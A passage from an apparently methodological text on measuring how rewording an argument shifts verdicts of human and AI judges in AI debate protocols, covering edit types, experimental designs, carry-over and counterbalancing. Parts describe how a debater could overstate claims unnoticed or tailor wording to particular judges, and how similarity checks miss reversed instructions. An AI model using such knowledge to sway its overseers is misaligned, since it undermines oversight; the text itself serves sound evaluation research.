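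Judges also differ in how readily they change a verdict. To compare them fairly, Chen and colleagues asked each model for a graded score and set the cutoff between verdicts so that every judge had an *S* of at least 0.90. This produced the averages reported earlier, *S* = 0.945 and *R* = 0.319. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most sensitive of the seven models, had an *R* of 0.561 and still missed more than two in five changes of meaning.

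All the meaning-changing edits made a claim go further than its evidence supports. Some widened its scope (the range of cases it covers), and others increased its strength (how firmly it is stated). The table gives the average share of verdicts that changed after each type of edit. The examples are invented.

| Type of edit | Example | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: stronger quantifier | "some students" → "all students" | 44.5% |
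| Scope: adjacent domain | "recall" → "recall and reasoning" | 44.5% |
| Scope: single result made general | "improved recall" → "improves recall" | 35.8% |
| Scope: wider population | "first-year students" → "students" | 29.9% |
| Strength: condition removed | "after a full night's sleep" deleted | 37.9% |
| Strength: intensifier added | "improved" → "markedly improved" | 23.5% |
| Strength: hedge removed | "may improve" → "improves" | 21.0% |
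| Meaning kept: clauses reordered | "Before the exam" moved to the front | 8.4% |
| Meaning kept: more formal wording | "quit" → "abandoned" | 5.3% |
| Meaning kept: new formatting | Sentence set in bold | 2.9% |

Sensitivity was 0.383 for scope and 0.262 for strength, a gap of 0.121 with a bootstrap interval from 0.052 to 0.189. All seven judges were more sensitive to scope, although for one the gap was only 0.003. The two groups overlap, since judges noticed a missing condition more often than they noticed a wider population. In a debate with judges like these, Alice could usually change "may improve" to "improves" without being penalized for overstating her evidence. However, these judges read single claims with their evidence, and in a debate Bob could point out the missing "may."

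Dycke and Gurevych's *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) applied a similar design to whole papers, which makes it similar to the caffeine example. Their soundness-critical edits broke the link between a paper's results and its conclusions, for instance by presenting a correlation as a cause. Their soundness-neutral edits switched between active and passive voice or British and American spelling, added small language errors, or changed the layout. Human annotators judged that 90.2% of a sample of the soundness-critical edits damaged the paper's soundness.

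None of the 12 automatic reviewers responded significantly more to broken reasoning than to neutral edits. To check that the test could detect a difference, Dycke and Gurevych added an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted flaw and lowered its score, and this reviewer showed a significant difference. They also kept the two groups of edits roughly similar in size, so that a reviewer reacting only to larger edits wouldn't seem to understand them. Edits that broke the reasoning changed 579 characters on average, and neutral edits changed 771.

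### Separating an edit from the rewriter's habits

A rewrite can keep every claim intact and still change more than the experimenter intended. A model asked for more formal wording may also correct typos and smooth out awkward sentences. Abdulhai and colleagues found that all three models shifted essays toward more analytical and more emotional language. If judges respond differently to a formal version, the cause could be one of these other changes.

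δ remains valid despite these side effects. If both versions deserve the same verdict, any difference in verdict probability is a real verdict shift, and a debate protocol has to tolerate it whatever its cause. The side effects do matter to a researcher who wants to claim that formal wording in particular makes judges less likely to vote for Alice.

Reber and colleagues deal with this problem by comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite. Suppose Alice's original argument *x* is in plain language. A model writes a formal version, *F*(*x*), and then turns the formal version back into plain language, giving *P*(*F*(*x*)). Both new versions have passed through the model, so both should carry its habits. Suppose that 62% of judges side with Alice on the original, 57% on the formal version and 60% on the version turned back into plain language. The two comparisons are:

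original and rewrite: *p*(*F*(*x*)) − *p*(*x*) = 0.57 − 0.62 = −0.05

two rewrites: *p*(*F*(*x*)) − *p*(*P*(*F*(*x*))) = 0.57 − 0.60 = −0.03

In these invented figures, Alice loses three points because of the formal wording. She loses the other two because of other changes the model makes when it rewrites, since the original and the twice-rewritten version are both in plain language but differ by two points.

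Reber and colleagues tested the method on a reward model by measuring how its score changed with whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter. They added typos only to the reviews that start with a vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote one of these to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the opening vowel but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing originals with rewrites made an opening vowel seem to lower the score, and more so as the number of typos grew, while comparing the two rewrites kept the estimated effect near zero.

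The proof that these errors cancel rests on two assumptions:

- **The side effects don't depend on the direction of the edit.** If a model adds words to make a text formal and cuts words to make it plain, comparing the two rewrites mixes formality with length. Keeping both within the same length band reduces this problem.
- **The side effects add the same amount to the score whatever the feature under study.** Verdict probabilities can break this assumption because they cannot exceed 100%. Smoother prose might add ten points to an argument that wins half its debates, but not to one that already wins 95%.

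The errors also cancel only on average, so an experimenter needs many arguments. With a single argument, the two rewrites might contain different accidental changes, and adding more judges would not remove them. The feature being varied must also suit the text. When Reber and colleagues asked for negative sentiment in a neutral question about folding clothes, the model wrote "frustratingly square."

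Judges should therefore read all three versions. If the original and the twice-rewritten version win equally often across many arguments, the model's habits probably have little net effect on verdicts, and comparing the original with the first rewrite is enough. The second rewrite needs the same human check as the first, because it could also change the meaning.

### A worked set for Alice's argument

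Alice's original sentence is "Forty of the 200 students quit the trial before the exam, and the researchers left them out of the analysis." It has 20 words, so a 10% band allows 18 to 22, and all six candidate edits in the table fall within it. "Words changed" is counted as before, and "overlap" is the number of distinct words that appear in both versions divided by the number that appear in either. The outcomes are invented.

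| Edited version | Words changed | Overlap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty of the 200 students quit the study before the exam, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. | 1 | 0.88 | Keep |
| Forty of the 200 students abandoned the trial before the exam, and the authors excluded them from the analysis. | 5 | 0.58 | Keep |
| Before the exam, forty of the 200 students quit the trial, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. | 6 | 1.00 | Keep |
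| Forty of the 200 participants dropped out before sitting the exam, and the team omitted them from the analysis. | 9 | 0.48 | Keep |
| Forty of the 200 students did not take the exam, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. | 4 | 0.67 | Reject |
| Four of the 200 students quit the trial before the exam, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. | 1 | 0.88 | Use as a meaning-changing edit |

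The rejected version may weaken the case for a flaw, even though all of its facts are true. Students who quit a caffeine trial may have done so because caffeine made them ill, which would bias the results, whereas students can miss an exam for unrelated reasons, such as a late bus. If two of the three people checking the edits say that the new version makes a weaker case, the experimenter can't count it as meaning-preserving. The experimenter can't use it as a meaning-changing edit either, unless the checkers agree that the correct verdict is now different.

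The "study" and "Four" versions are the same size on both scales, but only "Four" changes the correct verdict, because changing a word such as "four," "not," "all" or "may" can change what the whole sentence claims. A paraphrase can replace almost all the other words if each replacement means the same thing in context.

### Choosing a scale for edit size

Anyone can reproduce a count of changed words, but it exaggerates some edits. Moving "before the exam" to the front of a sentence counts as six changes, even though the words themselves stay the same. Word overlap treats the reordered sentence as identical to the original, so the edit size *s* is zero. If reordering moves verdicts at all, no value of the judge sensitivity constant *L* can satisfy δ ≤ *Ls*, because the right side is zero. A usable scale must give a positive size to every edit that could affect a judge.

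Another option is to use embeddings, which represent each text as a long list of numbers. Two embeddings can be compared by their cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when the embedding model represents the texts as similar. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, showed that this is a poor test of meaning. Two instructions that differed only in saying "withhold the study drug" or "administer the study drug" had a similarity of 0.9608. A deployed system that used such scores to catch changed instructions missed all 56 that Frias tried.

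This is because people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but paraphrase it by replacing most of the words. In Frias's examples, reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, while faithful paraphrases had about 0.06. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal overlap, the two best embedding models distinguished them fairly well. The test sets were small, with ten pairs in each group.

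Once people have confirmed that an edit preserves meaning, embedding distance may still work as a measure of the edit's size, since a score that mostly follows wording is close to what the experimenter wants. It should not replace the human check of meaning. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.417 with human ratings of similarity in meaning. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) reports that most automatic measures had a low to moderate correlation with human ratings of whether legal sentences kept their meaning, and regularly gave higher scores than people did.

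Human ratings come closest to capturing how different two versions seem to a reader, but the experimenter has to word the question carefully. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* found that people's ratings of overall similarity depended mainly on meaning, with form contributing separately. If raters score only differences in meaning, every edit that passed the checks will have a size near zero, and *L* will again be impossible to estimate. Raters should score meaning and wording separately, so that the experimenter can use the meaning score to accept or reject an edit and the wording score to measure its size.

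### Why one paraphrase is not enough

An experimenter who tests only the "abandoned" version and finds a five-point shift can't tell whether it came from the number of changed words or from the word "abandoned," which might make the students sound careless. Dycke and Gurevych recommend averaging over several neutral versions of a paper because their automatic reviewers reacted to superficial changes.

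The versions should also include edits of the same type in a range of sizes. Chen and colleagues found that the type of edit largely determined its size. Deleting a condition changed a sentence's length by a median of 13.0%, and adding an intensifier changed it by 4.3%. If all the small edits in an experiment add intensifiers and all the large ones delete conditions, a difference in how much they move verdicts could come from either size or type.

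One solution is to combine independent replacements. The "abandoned" version contains three: "quit" becomes "abandoned," "researchers" becomes "authors," and "left them out of" becomes "excluded them from." Applying them separately and in every combination produces seven versions, with 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5 changed words. "Abandoned" appears in four of them, those with 1, 2, 4 and 5 changed words, so the experimenter can begin to separate the effect of that word from the effect of changing more words. Estimating a slope against edit size requires such variation across many arguments.

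## Comparing wordings between judges or within the same judge

The experimenter has to decide which judges read which versions of an argument. In a **between-subject design**, each judge reads only one version, chosen at random. In a **within-subject design**, each judge reads two or more versions and gives a verdict on each. A within-subject design needs far fewer judges, but reading one version may influence a judge's verdict on the next.

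### What each design estimates

A between-subject design estimates the verdict shift δ. One random group reads the "quit" version of Alice's argument and another reads the "abandoned" version. The estimate is the difference between the two groups' shares of raters who side with Alice. This design matches the theory of doubly-efficient debate when the oracle is a rater drawn at random from the pool. Each answer comes from a new draw, so the rater has normally not seen another version of the question.

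A within-subject design records two verdicts from each judge, so it also gives the flip rate, *f*. The table sorts the 100 invented judges from Alice's debate by their two verdicts.

| | Alice wins on "abandoned" | Bob wins on "abandoned" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice wins on "quit"** | 47 | 15 | 62 |
| **Bob wins on "quit"** | 10 | 28 | 38 |
| **Total** | 57 | 43 | 100 |

Let *b* be the number of judges who side with Alice only on "quit" (15), *c* the number who side with her only on "abandoned" (10), and *N* the number of judges. Then:

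δ = |*b* − *c*| / *N* = 5/100 = 0.05

*f* = (*b* + *c*) / *N* = 25/100 = 0.25

Opposite flips cancel in δ but add up in *f*, so the flip rate is never smaller than the verdict shift. A between-subject experiment measures only the totals in the table, so it can only show that *f* lies between |*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x*′)| and the smaller of *p*(*x*) + *p*(*x*′) and 2 − *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x*′). For Alice's debate, these limits are the 5% and 81% given earlier.

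The flips that cancel still matter if a debater knows who the judge will be. If all 25 flips reflect lasting reactions to the wording, Alice would win 47 + 15 + 10 = 72 debates in 100 by showing each judge the version that works on that judge, compared with 62 if she always used "quit". The bound *K*δ does not cover this strategy, because it assumes that the wording depends only on the question. If the flips are instead random, knowing the judge does not help Alice. The experimenter needs a repeat arm, in which judges rule twice on the identical text, to distinguish lasting reactions from random flips.

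For an AI judge, the choice of design matters much less. A model can read the two versions in separate sessions, with no memory of the first. If its verdicts are independent random draws, its flip rate on one argument follows from the two verdict probabilities:

*f* = *p*(*x*)(1 − *p*(*x*′)) + *p*(*x*′)(1 − *p*(*x*))

If such a model had a 62% chance of giving a particular verdict on one version and a 57% chance on the other, its two verdicts would differ 48% of the time. Pairing its verdicts adds no information, so the experimenter can sample each version many times instead.

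### How many judges each design needs

An experiment's power is its chance of detecting a real shift. Researchers often aim for 80% power with a 5% risk of a false alarm, which requires the true shift to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The square of 2.80 is 7.84, which appears in both formulas below.

In a between-subject design, the number of judges needed for each version is about

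*n* = 7.84 × [*p*(*x*)(1 − *p*(*x*)) + *p*(*x*′)(1 − *p*(*x*′))] / δ²

When both probabilities are near 50%, the expression in square brackets is about 0.5. Detecting a five-point shift then takes 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 judges for each version and 3,140 in total. With Alice's probabilities of 62% and 57%, it takes about 1,510 for each version.

In a within-subject design, judges who give the same verdict twice contribute nothing to the difference, so the noise comes only from those who flip. The total number of judges needed is about

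*N* = 7.84 × *f* / δ²

If 15% of judges flip, detecting a five-point shift takes about 470 judges (7.84 × 0.15 / 0.0025). The exact formula has an extra term that barely changes this. The table gives rounded totals for verdict probabilities near 50%.

| Shift to detect | Between-subject | Within-subject, 15% flip | Within-subject, 25% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 780 | 120 | 200 |
| 5 points | 3,140 | 470 | 780 |
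| 2 points | 19,600 | 2,940 | 4,900 |
| 1 point | 78,400 | 11,760 | 19,600 |

When verdicts split close to 50/50, a within-subject design needs only a fraction *f* of the judges that a between-subject design needs, where *f* is the proportion of judges who flip. Each judge reads two debates, however, so the saving in reading time is smaller. At a flip rate of 15%, the within-subject design needs 940 verdicts instead of 3,140. If judges were so inconsistent that half of them flipped, it would need as many verdicts as the between-subject design. The experimenter rarely knows *f* in advance and should estimate it in a small pilot.

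### How the first version can affect the second verdict

Critics of within-subject designs worry about **carry-over**, which is any effect of the first version on the verdict about the second. A judge may recognize the caffeine debate and repeat the earlier verdict without reading closely. Another may notice that only a few words have changed, guess that the experiment is about wording, and answer as the experimenter seems to want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Or a judge may remember siding with Alice and not want to look inconsistent. Aczel, Szollosi and Bago (2018), in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within‐Subject Designs*, describe a long-standing assumption that people who discover the purpose of such an experiment will override their initial answer to make their choices coherent.

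In an extreme case, judges repeating their earlier verdicts could hide the effect of wording completely. Suppose half of the judges read "quit" first, the other half read "abandoned" first, and everyone repeats their first verdict. In the first round, 62% side with Alice on "quit" and 57% on "abandoned." In the second round, the groups swap versions but keep their verdicts, so Alice gets 57% on "quit" and 62% on "abandoned." The average shift across the two rounds is zero, and so is the flip rate, even though wording moved the first verdicts by five points.

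If only one judge in five repeats the first verdict and the rest judge the second version afresh, the average is four points instead of five. The flip rate also falls by a fifth.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, worked out the general rule. If we keep track of the direction of each shift and call the second-round shift minus the first-round shift the carry-over gap, then

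average of both rounds = first-round shift + ½ × carry-over gap

Carry-over biases the average only if reading "quit" first shifts judges' second verdicts by a different amount than reading "abandoned" first. If reading either version first makes judges three percentage points more favorable to Alice the second time, both second-round percentages rise by three points and the difference between them stays the same.

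Even if reading one version affects how judges respond to the next, the first-round verdicts still form a complete between-subject experiment, because judges give them before reading a second version. The effect could still distort the flip rate, since measuring it requires a second verdict from the same person.

### What happened when researchers compared the designs

Lambdin and Shaffer (2009), in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, gave 89 students both versions of three well-known experiments, in random order. One was the "Asian disease" problem, in which an epidemic threatens 600 people and participants choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. One version describes the certain option as saving 200 people and the other as letting 400 die, which is the same outcome, so the rewording preserves the meaning.

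Lambdin and Shaffer reported results for first answers and for all answers combined. Subtracting the first answers from the total gives the second answers. The table shows how many students chose the certain option, with gaps calculated from these counts.

| | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 34 of 45 (76%) | 12 of 44 (27%) | 48 points |
| Second answers | 21 of 44 (48%) | 18 of 45 (40%) | 8 points |
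| All answers | 55 of 89 (62%) | 30 of 89 (34%) | 28 points |

Lambdin and Shaffer concluded that the two designs gave consistent results, since both showed a clear effect of wording, but the size of the effect differed. It almost disappeared in the second answers, which pulled the combined estimate down to little more than half of the first-round estimate. The groups were small, so each round's gap is uncertain by about 20 points either way, but a 40-point drop from the first round to the second is hard to explain by chance.

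The other two experiments did not show the same pattern. In one, students chose which of two parents should get, or be denied, custody of a child, and the gap was 51 points in both rounds. In the other, they chose between lotteries, and the gap grew from 57 points to 69. An experimenter therefore can't apply a standard correction for carry-over.

Lambdin and Shaffer tested how easily people guess the purpose of such experiments by showing both versions to 72 other students and asking what the researcher was trying to find. Even with lenient marking, only 7% were right about the custody case and 3% about the lotteries. Experts predicted this poorly. Of the members of a society for decision research who responded, 54% rated the custody case as completely transparent. But 32% of students guessed the purpose of the disease problem, and one of the correct answers was "If rewording the question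 makes a difference in the choice." A debate rewording experiment tests the same hypothesis, so judges might guess it fairly often.

Political scientists Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) compared the designs with more people in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*. Across six studies, asking people more than once tended to give the same results as asking once, with much greater precision. One study asked about government spending on either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor." Liu and Zhang reanalyzed data from the 453 participants who answered both versions. On a three-point scale, support was 0.289 points lower for "welfare" using only first answers and 0.278 points lower using both answers, which cut the standard error from 0.070 to 0.033.

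In a larger replication, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran six experiments on three samples of American adults, 13,163 people in all, and randomly varied whether each person answered once or more than once. The effect was smaller with repeated questions in 16 of the 18 comparisons, by 20% on average (95% interval 11.5% to 28.5%). Half of the experiments asked the same question before and after people read something, and the other half compared two wordings within subjects. In the within-subject half, the average reduction was 15% and not statistically significant. That average includes one unusual result from a single sample, where asking about both locations for an opioid clinic made the effect 77% larger. Without it, the reduction was 23% and significant. *New Evidence and Design Considerations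 for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, a newer version of the study, also reports consistently smaller effects with repeated questions.

Jordan and colleagues still recommend repeated questions for most research, because repeated questions cut the standard error by 51% to 69% in the within-subject experiments at the same sample size. The same trade-off applies to debate. Suppose the true shift is five points, carry-over reduces the measured shift to four, and 15% of judges change their verdict between wordings. With 1,000 judges, a between-subject estimate has a standard error of 3.2 points, while a within-subject estimate has a standard error of 1.2 points and a bias of one point, for a typical error of about 1.6 points. The between-subject estimate becomes more accurate only above roughly 8,500 judges.

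But the direction of the error matters too. Someone checking that a shift is below a protocol's tolerance wants to avoid underestimating it, and carry-over usually produced underestimates in these experiments. A precise estimate that is too low may wrongly suggest that the protocol is safe, whereas a noisy but unbiased estimate has a wide interval that shows how uncertain it is.

### Memory, consistency and distance

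The replication also tested whether people remember their earlier answers. In the experiments that asked the same question before and after, 30% of answers changed. Of the people whose answers changed, half thought their view had stayed about the same, and another 11% reported a change in the wrong direction. It is very unlikely that these people were trying to match an answer they remembered.

But the effect shrank by 54% among people who correctly reported whether their answer had changed, and by only 2% among the rest. This suggests that people who remember their first answer feel some pressure to stick to it. The evidence is weak because the experiment affected who reported correctly, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

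Researchers often put the two questions as far apart as possible so that people forget the first. In this study, the effect instead shrank slightly with distance, by about 1% of its average size for each additional item between the questions. Other experiments filled much of the gap, so their content may have caused the decrease rather than the distance itself. Similarly, Lambdin and Shaffer found no significant difference between showing both versions on one page and on separate pages, though they could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

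None of these experiments used debates. A story about 40 students who left a caffeine trial is probably more memorable than a one-line question about welfare, so carry-over could be stronger when judges reread a whole debate. But a judge has a real decision to make and may read the second version carefully. Only an experiment on debate judges could show which effect is stronger.

### Problems with comparing different people

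Between-subject designs also draw criticism, because ratings from different groups may not be comparable. In 1999 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked one group to rate how large the number 9 is, on a scale from 1 to 10, and another group to rate 221. The average rating was higher for 9. Birnbaum argued that people who see only 9 compare it with other small numbers, while people who see only 221 compare it with other three-digit numbers.

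Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, showed that the original result came mostly from the scale. On the 1–10 scale, 9 again scored higher than 221 (6.10 to 4.51), partly because more than half of the people who saw 9 rated it 9. On a slider without numbers, 221 scored higher (3.79 to 2.61). But they also found new examples that the scale could not explain. People rated 9 above 009 and −2 above 2, presumably because the leading zeros made them think of larger numbers and the minus sign made them think of negative ones.

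A similar effect could occur in Alice's argument if one version mentions "40 students" and another "a fifth of the students." Readers might compare the first with the size of a classroom and the second with the dropout rates of other trials. If the experimenter asks them to rate the argument's strength, readers of the two versions may use the scale differently. Verdicts are less prone to this problem because each judge compares Alice with Bob within the same debate.

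If the wording changes which comparison comes to mind, and this changes the verdict, the change belongs in δ, because a judge in the actual protocol would also read only one version and supply their own comparison. Birnbaum's warning therefore limits what an experimenter may conclude about judges' beliefs, but it does not invalidate the measured shift in verdicts.

Seeing both versions can also make a difference more noticeable. Lambdin and Shaffer cite research on base rates (how common something is in a population) in which people who saw only one base rate seemed to ignore it, while people who saw several gave very different answers for each. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn, 2012) also describes cases in economics and psychology where the two designs disagree, and others where they agree.

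### Deciding whether to use the second verdicts

Liu and Zhang show that it is a mistake to test for carry-over and use each judge's second verdict only if the test finds none. The test compares the shifts in the two rounds, and this comparison is usually noisier than either shift. With the welfare data, an analyst had an 80% chance of detecting a wording effect of 0.20 scale points, but the carry-over gap had to reach 0.34 points to be detected as often.

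Choosing an estimate this way also makes its confidence interval misleading. In calculations based on the same study, 95% intervals contained the true effect 92% of the time when there was no carry-over gap, but only 43% of the time when the gap was 0.19 points.

Liu and Zhang recommend arguing from the subject matter that the gap is small, and then reporting how large it would have to be to overturn the result. If *t* is the estimated shift divided by its standard error, the smallest gap that makes a significant result insignificant is

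2 × (1 − 1.96/|*t*|) × estimated shift

With 470 judges, a five-point shift and a flip rate of 15%, the standard error is 1.77 points and *t* is 2.82. The result would stop being significant if the second-round shift were about three points larger than the first. In the eight papers examined, the gap between rounds averaged 35% of the estimated effect, while a gap averaging 117% would have been needed to overturn the result.

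This calculation protects the claim that wording has some effect, but not a claim that the effect is small, because carry-over in the opposite direction would make the estimate smaller than the true shift. To claim that the effect is small, the experimenter should rely on the first verdicts.

### Many arguments, one version of each

A compromise is to have each judge read many debates but only one version of each. Suppose 200 judges each read 16 debates, eight in the original wording and eight reworded, with the versions assigned at random. This produces 3,200 verdicts, 1,600 for each wording, which is about what the between-subject formula requires for a five-point shift, but with 200 judges instead of 3,140.

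No judge sees the same argument twice, so nobody can repeat a remembered verdict or compare two versions line by line. Each judge also contributes equally to both totals, so a judge who generally favors Alice's side doesn't distort the comparison. Judges can still get tired or notice a recurring style. Anyone using this design has to assume that earlier debates don't change the effect of wording in later ones, as political scientists do in conjoint experiments, where people make a series of choices between options that differ in several features.

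Jordan and colleagues used this design in part of their survey experiments. Each person took part in all six experiments, but in two chosen at random, they saw a single version and answered once.

The result is an average over debates, and each debate's shift remains uncertain. With 100 verdicts on each version of a debate, the margin of error for that debate is about 14 points. If formal wording helps Alice in some debates and hurts her in others, the average could be zero even though many individual shifts are large. The design also can't measure the flip rate, since no judge rules on two versions of the same argument. The sample-size formula is only a rough guide, because verdicts on the same debate tend to resemble each other.

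### Recording a judgment before and after

Another way to reduce noise is to ask judges for an opinion before they read the debate. Each judge then reads one version and gives a verdict, and the analysis adjusts for the initial opinion. If initial opinions and final verdicts correlate at *r*, the number of judges needed is multiplied by about 1 − *r*². A correlation of 0.5 would reduce 1,570 judges per version to about 1,180, and a correlation of 0.7 to about 800.

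In Jordan and colleagues' three experiments of this type, the standard error fell by 31% to 48%, and the effect shrank by 21% on average. The initial question may therefore change the effect being measured, even though each judge reads only one version. A judge who has already said that the caffeine study is sound may be harder to persuade, whatever the wording.

Recent experiments on AI debates illustrate both choices. Carro, Mester and colleagues recorded beliefs before and after a debate to measure how far the debate corrected them. In the detective-story study, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had each person judge only one debate, which ruled out carry-over but left a 95% interval 11 points wide. Recording initial opinions would probably have helped little there, since people have no reason to suspect anyone in a story they haven't read.

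### Choosing by the quantity wanted

An experimenter who wants to compare the verdict shift on a particular argument with a protocol's tolerance should use a between-subject design, in which each judge sees only one version of the argument, as judges in the protocol will. Showing each judge many arguments, each in one version, is a more efficient way to estimate the average effect of a type of edit, such as more formal wording. If the protocol asks judges for an opinion before the debate, the experiment should too. If it doesn't, the experimenter has to weigh the precision gained by asking against the risk that asking changes the effect.

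Measuring the flip rate requires a within-subject design with a repeat arm. The same design suits an experimenter who has only a few hundred judges and mainly wants to know whether wording affects them at all. If the order of the versions is random, the experimenter can estimate δ from each judge's first verdict and *f* from the pairs of verdicts.

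## Counterbalancing, repeated items and the choice of arguments

Random assignment makes groups of judges similar on average, but in any one experiment a group may happen to be lenient, or one wording may be paired with the stronger arguments. Experimenters can cancel out many of these imbalances by planning which judges read which versions, which is called **counterbalancing**. They still have to allow for judges who give a different verdict when they reread an identical argument, and for the chance that a result from a few arguments won't hold for others.

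### A schedule for four arguments in four wordings

Suppose an experimenter has four debates, one of them about the caffeine study. Alice's argument in each debate comes in four wordings: the original, a more formal version, a version with its clauses reordered, and a full paraphrase. Every judge should read all four debates and see all four wordings without reading the same argument twice. A **Latin square**, a grid in which each entry appears exactly once in every row and column, makes this possible.

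| | Debate 1 | Debate 2 | Debate 3 | Debate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | Original | Formal | Paraphrased | Reordered |
| **Group 2** | Formal | Reordered | Original | Paraphrased |
| **Group 3** | Reordered | Paraphrased | Formal | Original |
| **Group 4** | Paraphrased | Original | Reordered | Formal |

The judges read the debates from left to right. Suppose group 3 sides with Alice eight percentage points more often than the other groups, whatever the wording. Each wording gets a quarter of its verdicts from group 3, so all four averages rise by two points and the differences between them stay the same. The effect of an unusually strong argument cancels in the same way. The effect of fatigue also cancels, because each wording appears once in each position.

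This works only if every argument appears in every wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested AI judges with reworded instructions, but gave each item just one pair of wordings. They could measure how much rewording mattered, but not whether one instruction was more stable than another, because different instructions were used with different items.

In the square, only one group reads each version of each debate. To find the shift between the original and formal versions of debate 1, the experimenter has to compare group 1 with group 2, and differences between those groups no longer cancel. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, note that such a design mixes the effect under study with participants' particular reactions to particular items. For example, group 1 might include several statisticians who care a lot about missing students. Random assignment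 stops such differences from systematically favoring any wording, but they still add noise.

### Who speaks first and who has which label

Judges may also favor the side that comes first or the side labeled "A." These preferences can be strong even in a judge that gives consistent verdicts when the same comparison is repeated. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the AI model Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.979 out of 1 on repeated comparisons, yet it changed 36.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only 2.0%.

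An early version of Bellibatlu and colleagues' benchmark always put the correct answer first, so a judge that answered "A" every time looked accurate and perfectly stable. They fixed this by showing judges every comparison in both orders.

The experimenter can balance order and labels in the debate experiment by splitting each of the four groups into four subgroups. The table shows, for each subgroup, whether Alice speaks first or second and which letter she has.

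| | Debate 1 | Debate 2 | Debate 3 | Debate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subgroup a** | First, A | First, B | Second, B | Second, A |
| **Subgroup b** | First, B | Second, A | First, A | Second, B |
| **Subgroup c** | Second, A | Second, B | First, B | First, A |
| **Subgroup d** | Second, B | First, A | Second, A | First, B |

This gives 16 schedules. With 160 judges, ten follow each schedule, and every version of every debate receives 40 verdicts, ten for each combination of order and label.

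The experimenter should then record each verdict as a win for Alice or Bob, not for A or B. Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026) took a similar step in *To Manipulate or Not*, a study of conversations between AI models. Half of the conversations were about the statement that human activity is the primary cause of climate change, and half were about the statement that natural processes are. The researchers reversed the ratings from the conversations about natural processes, so that a high score always meant belief in human causes.

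Labels are easy to swap, but speaking order often is not, because a speech by Bob that answers Alice's makes no sense if it is printed first. The experimenter can swap opening statements that the debaters wrote without seeing each other's, or prepare a second transcript in which Bob speaks first and Alice's key sentence stays the same.

Balancing gives an average over the four layouts, which may hide differences between them. If Alice loses ten points from formal wording when she speaks first and none when she speaks second, the average loss is five points. If Alice always speaks first in the actual protocol, the experimenter should test only that order.

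### Carry-over that remains

Counterbalancing four wordings, like reversing the order of two, removes carry-over only if the carry-over affects every wording equally. Suppose a formal argument gains four points when the judge has just read a plain one, because the contrast makes it sound more careful, and no other sequence has any effect. Counterbalancing would not fully remove that advantage from the formal wording's average score.

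In the schedule above, each wording comes directly after each of the others once. The formal version follows the original only in group 1, so its average is one point too high. Many Latin squares produce a larger error. For example, if the first row is original, formal, reordered, paraphrased, and each later row moves the one above it one step to the left, the formal version follows the original in three of the four groups and the error is three points. Recruiting more judges would not reduce the error in either case.

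The first debate each judge reads is free of carry-over, but in this schedule it is always debate 1. If each judge read the debates in a random order, each of the four would come first for some judges, but the wordings would then follow one another equally often only on average.

### How often judges contradict themselves

In a repeat arm, judges rule again on the identical text. Suppose a judge's verdicts are independent draws, each with probability *p* of going to Alice. Two verdicts differ if the first goes to Alice and the second to Bob, or the other way round. Each of these has probability *p*(1 − *p*), so

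repeat flip rate = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

The flip rate is 50% at *p* = 0.5, 37.5% at 0.75, 18% at 0.9 and 2% at 0.99. Close debates therefore produce many flips even when the wording is unchanged.

Developers often try to make AI judges consistent by setting the temperature to zero, which reduces the randomness in how a model picks its words. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found that verdicts still varied at this setting. Across ten identical runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5% and 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped 4.9% overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once.

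*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar spread for two GPT models at a temperature of 1. Their verdicts flipped about 14% of the time on average, but one model reached 56% on one question. A small sample can exceed the formula's maximum of 50%. If ten verdicts split five to five, 25 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, which is 56%.

The repeat arm should use the same arguments as the wording comparison, because noise is concentrated in close cases. Repeating only easy debates would make the judges look steadier than they are, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute the extra flips in the wording comparison to the rewording.

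### Subtracting the noise

As calculated earlier, an AI judge that sides with Alice 62% of the time on "quit" and 57% of the time on "abandoned" gives different verdicts on the two versions 48.3% of the time. That looks like extreme sensitivity to wording, but its repeat flip rates are 47.1% for "quit" and 49.0% for "abandoned," an average of 48.1%. For independent draws, the difference is always the square of the verdict shift:

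flip rate between wordings − average repeat flip rate = (*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x*′))² = δ²

Here the difference is 0.25 percentage points, or 0.0025, which is 0.05². Subtraction removes the noise but gives δ², not δ. With several arguments, it gives the average of δ² across them.

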